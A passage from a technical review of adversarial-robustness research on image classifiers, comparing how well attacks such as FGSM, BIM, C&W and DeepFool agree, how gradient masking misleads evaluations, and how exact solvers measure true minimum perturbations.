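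Images also differ widely in how fragile they are, which makes it easier for attacks to agree on their order. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) ran DeepFool on 16,500 ImageNet photographs with AlexNet and VGG-19. The average perturbation was about a thousandth of the image's norm, but individual values spanned several orders of magnitude, and some classes were consistently easier to attack than others. An attack that overestimates one image's distance by 30% and another's by 10% will rarely reverse their order if the true distances differ tenfold.

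A high correlation between two attacks can come from a set of images whose true distances vary widely as much as from accurate attacks. As a rough calculation, if the true distances typically vary by a factor of 3 from image to image, and each attack adds its own random error, typically a factor of 1.3, the correlation between the logarithms of their estimates is about 0.95. If the distances vary by only a factor of 1.5, the correlation falls to about 0.70, even though the attacks' errors are the same size.

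### Rank correlations with the fast gradient sign method

No study seems to report image-by-image correlations among C&W, DeepFool and BIM across several networks and datasets. The published coefficients cover only some pairs of attacks, and the fullest set compares the other attacks with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

That set comes from Vyas Raina and Mark Gales, in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*. They wanted to predict which images are easy to attack on a network that wasn't used to train their predictor, so they needed to know whether how easy an image is to attack depends on the attack. They tested VGG-19, ResNeXt-29 and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of 10. For each image, they estimated the smallest perturbation with FGSM and with several other attacks. They computed Spearman's rank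 correlation between the perturbation sizes from FGSM and those from each of the other attacks.

| Attack compared with FGSM | Dataset | VGG-19 | ResNeXt-29 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | CIFAR-10 | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.950 |
| BIM | CIFAR-100 | 0.946 | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.951 |
| PGD | CIFAR-100 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| C&W | CIFAR-10 | 0.869 | 0.820 | 0.945 |
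| C&W | CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| L-BFGS | CIFAR-10 | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.938 |
| L-BFGS | CIFAR-100 | 0.936 | 0.907 | 0.928 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM from a random starting point. L-BFGS is an older optimisation attack that resembles C&W. Raina and Gales also tested JSMA, which changes a few influential pixel values by a large amount. Its coefficients on CIFAR-10 were 0.838, 0.852 and 0.901.

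These figures support the view that one attack is enough more strongly than their range alone suggests. PGD is a close relative of FGSM, while C&W has a different objective and loss. If the kind of search determined which images look fragile, PGD should track FGSM much better than C&W does, but the figures for both average 0.90 over the three networks and two datasets.

The coefficients depend more on the network than on the attack. On CIFAR-10, every attack in the table has a coefficient of at least 0.938 on DenseNet and at most 0.866 on ResNeXt-29. Each coefficient compares an attack with FGSM, so the simplest explanation is that FGSM ranks images badly on ResNeXt-29. The true distances may also vary less on that network, which would lower every coefficient.

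The coefficients do not vary consistently with depth. VGG-19 has 19 layers, ResNeXt-29 has 29 and the DenseNets have at least 121. On CIFAR-10, the deepest network has the highest agreement for all the attacks. On CIFAR-100, C&W's coefficient falls from 0.928 to 0.919 to 0.910 as depth increases, but BIM's falls and then rises slightly. Neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of depth, because there are only three networks and they also differ in design.

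Two attacks whose estimates have a rank correlation of 0.82 can still order many pairs of images differently. If the estimates follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, the attacks put about 81% of all pairs in the same order, compared with about 90% at a correlation of 0.95 and 50% for unrelated rankings. The attacks will therefore agree on which images are among the very fragile and which are among the very robust, but they can often disagree about two images of similar difficulty.

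Other results from Raina and Gales suggest that the attacks agree less on images that are hard to attack. They called an image attackable if FGSM needed a perturbation below 0.05 and robust if it needed one above 0.39. When they switched to PGD, a stronger attack, they lowered these thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. The attackable threshold fell by a factor of 1.7 and the robust threshold by 3.9, whereas both should have fallen by the same factor if PGD's perturbations were a fixed fraction of the size of FGSM's. This is only a hint, because they chose the thresholds themselves, but it is consistent with FGSM overshooting most on the images that are hardest to attack.

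They also trained detectors on FGSM's results and tested them with PGD on a fourth network, a wide ResNet. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that qualify with the share of qualifying images that the detector flags, and has a maximum of 1. For images that were attackable on all four networks, the detectors scored 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100. An image's fragility under one attack on three networks therefore carries over well to a different attack on a fourth. For images that were robust on all four, the scores were 0.048 and 0.233, down from 0.251 and 0.565 when FGSM also defined the test. F1 depends on how many images qualify, and the new thresholds changed that number, so the drop overstates the disagreement by an unknown amount.

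The appendix with the C&W coefficients gives neither the attack's settings nor the norm used to measure its perturbation sizes. If C&W ran in ℓ2, its usual norm, the coefficients compare an ℓ2 attack with an ℓ∞ attack, and some of the disagreement would remain even if each attack found the smallest possible perturbation.

### What those coefficients imply for BIM and C&W

BIM and C&W can each correlate strongly with FGSM but less strongly with each other. We can calculate the lowest possible correlation between them from their correlations with FGSM.

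Take one attack's ranks for all the images and subtract their mean. The result is a list of numbers, which we can treat as an arrow in a space with one dimension per image. The rank correlation between two attacks is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 1 means an angle of zero, and a correlation of 0 means a right angle. The angle between BIM and C&W can be at most the sum of their angles to FGSM. Writing x for BIM, y for C&W and z for FGSM, the formula for the cosine of a sum gives

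r_xy ≥ r_xz · r_yz − √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

On ResNeXt-29 with CIFAR-10, the correlation coefficient with FGSM is 0.866 for BIM and 0.820 for C&W. Treated as cosines, these coefficients correspond to angles of 30.0° and 34.9° from FGSM. BIM and C&W could therefore be as much as 64.9° apart, so the correlation between them could be as low as 0.42. On DenseNet the angles are 18.2° and 19.1°, so the correlation between BIM and C&W must be at least about 0.80.

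| Network and dataset | BIM with FGSM | C&W with FGSM | Guaranteed minimum, BIM with C&W | Product of the two coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-10 | 0.866 | 0.820 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.950 | 0.945 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-100 | 0.914 | 0.919 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
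| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.921 | 0.910 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

(All of this assumes that the three attacks ranked the same images. If C&W failed on some and the calculation left them out, even the guaranteed minimum need not hold.)

By the same calculation, a coefficient of 0.42 would mean that BIM and C&W rank only about 64% of pairs in the same order. The guarantee is therefore weak on ResNeXt-29, but it is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that BIM and C&W depart from FGSM in opposite directions.

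A more natural assumption is that each image has one underlying difficulty, and that each attack measures it with an error unrelated to the others' errors. The correlation between BIM and C&W is then at least the product of their correlations with FGSM (the last column of the table). It equals the product only if FGSM measures the difficulty perfectly. FGSM is the crudest of the three attacks, so the true correlation would be higher. On ResNeXt-29 with CIFAR-10, it could reach 0.95 if BIM measured the difficulty without error.

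That assumption can fail in a way that weakens the argument. BIM and FGSM use the same loss and the same norm. On a network where the gradients of that loss are misleading, both would overestimate the perturbation needed for the same images, while C&W, with its logit loss, might not. BIM's agreement with FGSM would then partly reflect a shared error, and its agreement with C&W could fall below the product. From these data, 0.8 or more is a reasonable guess for the coefficient between BIM and C&W on ordinarily trained networks, but computing it directly from the perturbation sizes would take only minutes.

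Weaker correlations with a shared third measure guarantee little agreement between two attacks. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) tested 12 ImageNet networks with DeepFool and FGSM and compared their accuracy under attack with a score based on how each network groups images internally. At the perturbation sizes where the score worked best, it accounted for 66% of the variation between networks under DeepFool and 44% under FGSM. These shares correspond to correlations of 0.81 and 0.66, which together guarantee only that the networks' results under the two attacks have a correlation of at least 0.10.

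### DeepFool against C&W

Raina and Gales did not test DeepFool, so their figures give no bound for it. The closest image-by-image evidence comes from *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), in which Etmann, Lunz and colleagues studied why more robust networks have gradients that look more like the input image. For each image, they computed what they call the linearised robustness, the distance DeepFool estimates in its first step, before any correction for curvature.

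Etmann and colleagues plotted this estimate against C&W's ℓ2 distance for 1,000 images on an MNIST network and 1,000 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They describe the correlation as high in both cases but give no coefficient. Even the 50-layer ResNet was close enough to linear for one step of DeepFool to correlate well with a full C&W search.

The attacks may agree more closely on their networks than on most others. They trained all of the networks with a penalty on large gradients, which makes a network more robust, and they suspect that on ImageNet the penalty also made the networks more linear. Greater linearity would bring DeepFool's first step closer to C&W's result.

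Etmann and colleagues also ran C&W, an ℓ2 version of BIM and a simple line search along the gradient on 16 MNIST networks and a series of ImageNet networks with different penalties. C&W and BIM consistently found smaller perturbations than the line search, but the pattern was the same with every attack. The more robust ImageNet networks had gradients that matched the image better, and on MNIST the match improved with robustness and then levelled off.

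The same study shows that two measures whose medians rise together across networks can still be unrelated from image to image. The median match between gradient and image rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary across the ImageNet networks, but the two quantities had no visible correlation across the images of a single ImageNet network.

This matters for the largest direct comparison of DeepFool and C&W, which concerns groups of images. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, asked whether networks are less robust for some groups than for others, such as photographs of people of one ethnicity. For a group P they drew a robustness curve from the attack's estimates and compared the area under it with the area for all other images:

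σ(P) = (area for P − area for the rest) / (area for the rest).

Since that area is the mean distance, σ(P) is positive when the group is on average further from the boundary than everyone else. Nanda and colleagues computed it for 151 groups from five datasets on each of five networks (AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and SqueezeNet). σ had the same sign under DeepFool and C&W in 708 of the 755 comparisons, or 94%.

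On UTKFace, one of the datasets, the networks estimate people's ages from their faces. Under both attacks, faces labelled Black were less robust than the rest on all five networks. Someone auditing these networks for unequal treatment would have reached the same conclusion with either attack.

The two attacks agree with each other much more closely than either does with randomized smoothing, which Nanda and colleagues also used. Smoothing labels many noisy copies of an image and derives a distance within which the averaged label should not change. Its signs matched those of the attacks in at least 75% of cases on three of the datasets, but in only a little over half on CIFAR-100. Nanda and colleagues caution against reading much into this, because smoothing measures a modified network rather than the original one.

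The 94% overstates how well DeepFool and C&W agree on individual images. Averaging over the 100 test images in a CIFAR-100 class shrinks unrelated errors tenfold, so the two attacks could rank the images within a class quite differently and still agree that the class as a whole is fragile. Comparing only signs also leaves out the size of the difference, so the attacks count as agreeing if a group is 2% more robust than the rest under one and 40% more robust under the other. Of the 151 groups, 120 come from CIFAR-100, whose images are counted twice, once in 100 classes and again in 20 broader ones.

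### Across datasets and families of networks

Agreement about whole datasets is even easier to obtain, and sometimes it gives no information about the images. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports the mean ℓ2 size of the perturbations from several attacks on four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The attacks include two forms of BIM, one that stops as soon as the label changes (BIM-a) and one that runs for all its iterations (BIM-b).

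| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-b | BIM-a | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.45 | 6.73 | 2.67 | 1.55 |
| SVHN | 7.08 | 6.16 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.61 | 4.07 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The datasets are in the same order in all four columns. For FGSM, however, the order mostly reflects the budgets the experimenters chose. A perturbation that moves each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 0.049 has an ℓ2 length of 2.74, no matter how close the decision boundary is. BIM-b has the same problem because it tends to use up its budget. Only the agreement between BIM-a and C&W provides much evidence about the images, though SVHN and Fashion-MNIST are almost tied under BIM-a.

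The attacks also disagree on a second set of networks in the same study, which describe each image by a fixed vocabulary of visual features. On MNIST, BIM-a's mean is 3.30 and C&W's is 0.04, so MNIST is the hardest of the four datasets to attack according to BIM-a and by far the easiest according to C&W. The 0.04 is so far from the other values that it may be a mistake in the table, but anyone relying on one attack would have no way to notice.

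The attacks can appear to agree just as closely in comparisons between networks. In *ROBY* (2020), the success rates of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks rank ResNet-101, DenseNet and two MobileNets in the same order on CIFAR-10. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found with both BIM and C&W that more accurate ImageNet networks tend to be less robust.

It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to other networks. Dong, Liu and colleagues studied 25 networks from four families, including VGGs with 11 to 19 layers and ResNets with 18 to 101. They attacked each network with FGSM, JSMA and C&W, retrained it on the resulting adversarial examples, and correlated 25 measures of coverage, robustness and attack quality across the original and retrained networks. They did not correlate the attacks' perturbation sizes with one another, although their data would have allowed it. They checked whether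 the correlations they computed held from one setting to the next.

Many correlations between robustness measures changed with the dataset or architecture. On MNIST, attacks with larger ℓ2 perturbations were associated with smaller gains in the CLEVER score after retraining, but this association disappeared on CIFAR-10. Networks of the GoogLeNet family often had correlations of the opposite sign to those of the LeNet and VGG families. Replacing Kendall's coefficient, which counts the pairs that two measures put in the same order, with Spearman's or Pearson's made little difference. Because the architecture mattered much more than the statistic, coefficients from one VGG, one ResNeXt and the DenseNets are weak evidence of how well the attacks would agree on a network from another family.

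## The view that a single attack can mislead

Most of the evidence that attacks agree comes from ordinarily trained networks, whose gradients usually lead towards the decision boundary. When a network's gradients don't lead there, an attack finds only a large perturbation or none at all. It would do the same on a robust network, so someone who runs only that attack can't tell the two apart.

### How an attack can fail on a fragile network

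BIM follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which can vanish when a network is very confident. The network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ), and the loss for the true class y is −log p_y. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image is

Σ pᵢ (∇Zᵢ − ∇Z_y), summed over the rival classes i.

Each rival class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. If the true class leads a rival by 5 logits, the rival's probability is about 0.007. The gradient is small but usable, because BIM keeps only the signs of its entries. If the lead is 500 logits, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient rounds to zero and BIM leaves the image unchanged.

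C&W and DeepFool avoid this problem when they work on logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies DeepFool's logit gap and the gap's gradient by 100, and these factors cancel when DeepFool computes its step. C&W needs a constant c 100 times smaller, which its binary search will find if the search range extends low enough. But a DeepFool implementation that uses probabilities instead of logits can stall as BIM does.

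Non-differentiable components hinder all three attacks. A defence may round pixel values, compress the image or switch neurons on and off abruptly, and the gradient through such a component may be zero, undefined or valid only over a tiny distance. DeepFool is affected most because its step length depends on the gradient's size. If the computed gradient is a tenth of the network's average slope on the way to the boundary, DeepFool's step is ten times too long. BIM's step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size, and C&W's optimiser rescales its steps.

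Randomness in a network can distort an attack's estimate in either direction. If the network adds noise to each image, a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless on the next, and the attack overestimates the perturbation needed to fool the network. The attack can also underestimate it, because a random network sometimes mislabels an image by chance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that one defended MNIST classifier mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. C&W keeps the smallest successful perturbation from thousands of iterations, so it is the most likely of the three attacks to keep one that succeeded by chance.

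C&W is also weakened most by too few iterations, since it may need thousands for each value of c. BIM is more sensitive to the step size. If it takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, and a single reversal leaves it at 80% of the budget.

Finally, an attack's mean perturbation can be misleadingly small when the attack fails on the hard images, because the mean covers only successes. Carlini and Wagner tested a loss based on the gap between probabilities instead of logits. As they moved from the easiest target class to a random one and then to the hardest, the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 44% to 18%, and its mean ℓ2 perturbation fell from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93. With the logit loss, the attack always succeeded, and the mean rose from 1.94 to 3.47 to 6.03, as it should when the task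 gets harder. BIM is especially prone to this error because it fails on every image that needs a larger perturbation than the largest budget the user tries.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a misleading attack involves a defence called defensive distillation. Its designers, Papernot and colleagues, trained one network, then trained a second with the same architecture, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. While training both networks, they divided the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The second network classified new images without this division.

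Training pushes a network to be confident, and when the logits are divided by a temperature T before the softmax, they must be about T times larger to reach the same confidence. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. Without the division, logits that large saturate the softmax.

The defence looked very effective against the attacks of the time, cutting their success rate from 95% to 0.5%. It also seemed to work better as T increased. On MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

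Carlini and Wagner found that all the earlier attacks failed on distilled networks, but C&W succeeded on every image. Its mean ℓ2 perturbation on MNIST, with the easiest target, was 1.7, compared with 1.36 for an undistilled network. Across distillation temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and C&W's mean distance was −0.05. Raising the temperature made the earlier attacks fail more often without moving the decision boundary farther from the images.

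On CIFAR-10 the mean perturbation roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36, although Carlini and Wagner describe the benefit of distillation as marginal. A perturbation of 0.36 is still tiny, since spreading it evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Carlini and Wagner traced the failure of L-BFGS, the older optimisation attack, to vanishing gradients in its loss. The attack worked again when they gave it their logit loss, or when they divided the logits by T before the softmax. They also attributed DeepFool's failure to vanishing gradients, which suggests that they had in mind a version of DeepFool that used probabilities. The division also restored a usable gradient for the fast gradient sign method, but that attack still failed, and they could not explain why.

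They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They ran C&W on an ordinary network with a large margin κ, so that it assigned the wrong label with high confidence, and then gave the resulting images to the distilled network. At κ = 40, the attack transferred every time.

### Obfuscated gradients and later re-evaluations

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, asked how common such failures were. Gradient masking can arise when a network learns during training to mislead an attack, but the authors use "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which a defence's design guarantees masking. They distinguish shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable step or unstable arithmetic; stochastic gradients, which vary randomly between computations; and gradients that vanish or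 explode because the defence runs a network many times in a row.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

They relied mainly on two simple techniques. If a defence had a non-differentiable component, they ran the defence as designed but replaced that component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence only cleans up an image slightly, the approximation can be a function that leaves the image unchanged. If a component was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

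Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences. By then nearly all designers were testing against adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence, but the tests were incomplete. The table gives three cases from Athalye and colleagues, then three from Tramèr and colleagues. Accuracy is the share of images that the network still labels correctly under attack, within the perturbation limit that the defence's designers set.

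| Defence | Accuracy reported by its designers | Accuracy after re-evaluation | Why the earlier attacks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Pixel values become on/off codes with no useful gradient |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | The attack covered only a small, fixed set of random patterns |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | The designers did not attack through the image-cleaning step |
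| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Neurons switch on and off abruptly |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Repeated logarithms make the gradient numerically unstable |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | The attacks took too few steps, and the steps were too small |

Thermometer encoding made the network less robust. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation limit. The designers had trained their network against a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

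The k-winners-take-all case shows that agreement between attacks can be a bad sign. Its designers ran C&W and DeepFool, which minimise the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, but measured accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit. These attacks should have left accuracy much higher than ℓ∞ attacks did, but Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the figures were often within a few percentage points of each other. They broke the defence by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps in the network's output.

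Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for ordinary adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. Almost all of these cases involve defended networks, so we can't infer from them how often C&W, DeepFool or BIM fails on an undefended one.

### The reply that these are failures of use

Someone who favors using a single attack can reply that the evaluators used their attacks badly. C&W alone was enough to break defensive distillation. Tramèr and colleagues say their re-evaluations needed only well-known tools, and they call the problem methodological rather than technical. On this view, a researcher should run one good attack, check that it worked, and fix it if it didn't.

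The diverse ensemble's designers tested it with ten iterations of BIM and PGD, each with a step size of a tenth of the perturbation budget, and reported 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by tripling PGD's step size. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and 10% with 250, and more iterations made no further difference. Attacking each image three times reduced it to 7%.

Better settings had removed most of the error and PGD had converged, but 7% of the images still looked robust. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to the Brendel & Bethge attack, which searches differently, starting from a badly distorted image that the network already mislabels and moving along the decision boundary towards the original. Accuracy fell to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats.

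*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) treats failed attacks as software bugs that automatic tests can catch. These tests overlap with the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, and together they give a practical set of checks.

| Check | Result that suggests the attack failed |
|---|---|
| Inspect the gradient | It is zero, or its computation returns an error |
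| Sample the loss within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | It varies by 10% or more on average |
| Run more iterations | The last ten still supply at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Restart from random points | Repeats succeed on images where the first run failed |
| Compare with a one-step attack | The one-step attack does better |
| Run an attack that uses no gradients, or sample at random | It finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed |
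| Enlarge the budget | Success does not rise, or never reaches 100% |
| Look back along the attack's path | An earlier point was adversarial, but the final one is not |

The budget check works because, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. The network gives that square one label, so with ten classes of similar size its robust accuracy cannot be much above 10%. The designers of the error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at this budget, so their attack must have failed. They had interpreted the same results as evidence against gradient masking.

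C&W and DeepFool have no perturbation budget to enlarge, but their failures are just as informative. Some image with another label always exists, so a perturbation that changes the label always exists too. If either attack finds none, its search has failed. It is harder to notice when the search succeeds but returns a perturbation twice as large as necessary, so the checks on iterations, restarts and gradient-free attacks matter more in that case.

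Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point on the attack's path even when an earlier one had succeeded. Checking the earlier points catches this fault. In BIM with a search over budgets, the same fault would record a successful budget as a failure and increase the reported distance.

The checks weaken the case against using a single attack, but they don't remove it. Pintor and colleagues stress that an attack can pass every test and still miss a smaller perturbation, just as software that passes its tests can contain bugs. Some repairs are also hard to automate. If an attack gets stuck because of its loss function, someone has to work out a better one, and Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. In practice, checking for a failed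 search often means running another attack, so the evaluation no longer relies on just one.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

These failures still occur. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests classifiers for paper ballots, and its attacks on a small convolutional network and on ResNet-20 ran into gradients of exactly zero. The trained networks often gave one of the two classes a probability of 1, and the cause was floating-point arithmetic, much as it had been with distillation. On a VGG-16, an attack's success did not rise steadily with the budget, which is another of the warning signs.

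A modified version of the difference-of-logits-ratio loss solved the problem. Like C&W's loss, the original version uses the gap between logits, but it divides that gap by the one between the largest and third-largest logits, so scaling the logits has no effect. It therefore needs at least three classes. BIM with its usual cross-entropy loss would have stalled on these networks because of the arithmetic, not because of a component designed to hide gradients.

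*Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defence, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through it, but failed against attacks that needed no gradients and against some that used gradients from a substitute. Testing it with only the first kind of attack would have made it look far more robust than it is. Another defence, a version of the compression model CRDR, held up against the whole range of attacks. Attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or close to it, though substitute gradients sometimes worked better at the large perturbation budget of 16/255.

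Theorists are also still studying the problem. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) concerns the numerical errors that arise with cross-entropy loss. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes work on gradient masking as "still evolving". It cites a finding that some settings of TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, mask gradients and inflate robustness estimates. It also cites evidence that evaluators have computed incorrect gradients through defences that clean images with a diffusion model. These individual cases show that masking persists but not how common it is.

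### Taking the smallest value for each image

Keeping the smallest perturbation that any attack finds for each image also helps when a researcher doesn't know which attacks failed. On a distilled network, DeepFool and BIM may return no perturbation or a very large one, but C&W's result still gives a tight estimate of robustness.

Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, which is stricter than choosing the attack with the best average. Suppose one attack finds perturbations of 1 and 4 on two images, and another finds 3 and 1. Their averages are 2.5 and 2, so the better attack gives 2. Keeping the smaller value for each image gives 1 and 1, with an average of 1. In general,

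average over images of (smallest over attacks) ≤ smallest over attacks of (average over images).

The two sides are equal only if one attack is at least as good as the others on every image. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, give reason to doubt that such an attack exists. They took apart well-known attacks, including BIM, DeepFool and C&W, and recombined their losses, optimisers and other components into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They compared each attack with the lowest network accuracy that any of the attacks achieved at the same attack budget. How well an attack did depended heavily on the dataset, the limits set for the attacker, and whether the network had undergone adversarial training. A researcher therefore can't safely pick the best attack for a new network in advance.

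An extra attack may add little if it resembles the others. Tramèr and colleagues note that BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. C&W, DeepFool and BIM differ more, since C&W's logit loss can succeed where cross-entropy saturates. But all three follow the network's gradients, and where those are useless, the smallest perturbation they find can still be far larger than the smallest one that would fool the network. A better set of attacks includes one that doesn't use gradients, such as an attack that relies only on the network's predicted labels.

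## How close the attacks come to the true minimum

A perturbation that fools a network shows that the smallest such perturbation is no larger, but not how much smaller it might be. On small networks, a solver can compute the minimum exactly, and two studies have used solvers to measure how much larger the attacks' perturbations are. Nobody can compute the exact minimum on large networks, so researchers compare each attack's perturbation with the smallest one found by any of a large set of attacks.

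### How a solver finds the smallest perturbation

Exact verification suits networks made of linear steps and ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive, in which case it is "on", and returns zero otherwise, in which case it is "off". Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the whole network is linear.

Suppose we want to know whether any perturbation of ℓ∞ size δ or less changes the label. We can write the question as a list of constraints:

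- Each linear step gives equations between the values before and after it.
- Each ReLU is either off, with an input of at most zero and an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input.
- Every pixel value stays within δ of its original value and inside the legal range.
- The logit of some wrong label is at least as high as that of the original label.

The solver either finds an image that meets all the constraints or proves that none exists, and no attack can provide such a proof. A binary search over δ then locates the minimum, starting with the range from zero to the size of a known adversarial perturbation. Each step runs the solver at the midpoint, then lowers the upper end of the range if the solver finds an image or raises the lower end if it proves there is none.

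A network with a single input shows the idea. Let its score be

f(x) = 3 − x − 5 · ReLU(−x − 0.5),

and let the label change when the score falls to zero. The starting point is x = 0, where the score is 3. When the ReLU is off, x is at least −0.5 and the score is 3 − x, which reaches zero at x = 3. When it is on, the score is 5.5 + 4x, which reaches zero at x = −1.375. A solver considers both cases, so it finds the true minimum of 1.375. An attack that follows the gradient from the start moves to the right, because the score falls in that direction, and returns 3.

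Each ReLU has two cases, so 100 ReLUs have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them individually, but no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in every case. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given ℓ∞ distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so finding an adversarial example means finding values that make the formula true. This result concerns the worst case. Trained networks may be easier, but solvers still run out of time on networks far smaller than those in everyday use.

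The norm also affects how easily a solver can handle the limit on perturbation size. An ℓ∞ limit is a range for each pixel value. An ℓ1 limit needs absolute values, which a solver can encode through the identity |r| = ReLU(2r) − r by adding one ReLU per pixel value. An ℓ2 limit involves squares, which linear constraints cannot express. Neither of the two exact studies measured ℓ2 distances, so they give no direct evidence about the ℓ2 versions of C&W and DeepFool that most papers use.

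### C&W on a small MNIST network

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the distances found by C&W with the exact minimum distances found by the solver Reluplex. The network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and it classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. The researchers also trained a second version adversarially.

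The experiment used ten images, with a separate search for the smallest perturbation that would produce each of the nine wrong labels. That makes 90 searches for every combination of network and norm. Each search started from C&W's result and narrowed the range to 0.001. The table covers only the searches that Reluplex completed.

| Network and norm | Completed searches | Mean C&W distance | Mean true minimum | Average improvement on C&W |
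|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In ℓ∞, C&W averaged about 12% from optimal on both networks. (The 34.9% figure comes from six searches, too few to be reliable.) But in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best perturbation C&W had found. When the minimum is 40% smaller, C&W's distance is 67% too large.

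The completed searches on the ordinary network were also the easier ones. C&W's mean distance was 0.042 for these 38 and 0.063 for all 90, so the mean for the 52 unfinished ones was nearly 0.08. If we include the unfinished searches, using the smallest perturbation Reluplex found before time ran out, the average improvement over C&W drops to 6%. That figure may understate C&W's distance from the true minimum, because a longer search might have found smaller perturbations.

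Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to local minima. In the worst cases they examined, gradient descent first moved away from the closest adversarial example, then settled on a more distant part of the decision boundary, as in the one-input network above. To check this, they moved the image a small step towards the known minimum before starting gradient descent, which then converged to that minimum. Random steps helped little. In one dimension, a random step has an even chance of going the right way, but an MNIST image has 784 dimensions, and a random direction in that space is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction of the minimum.

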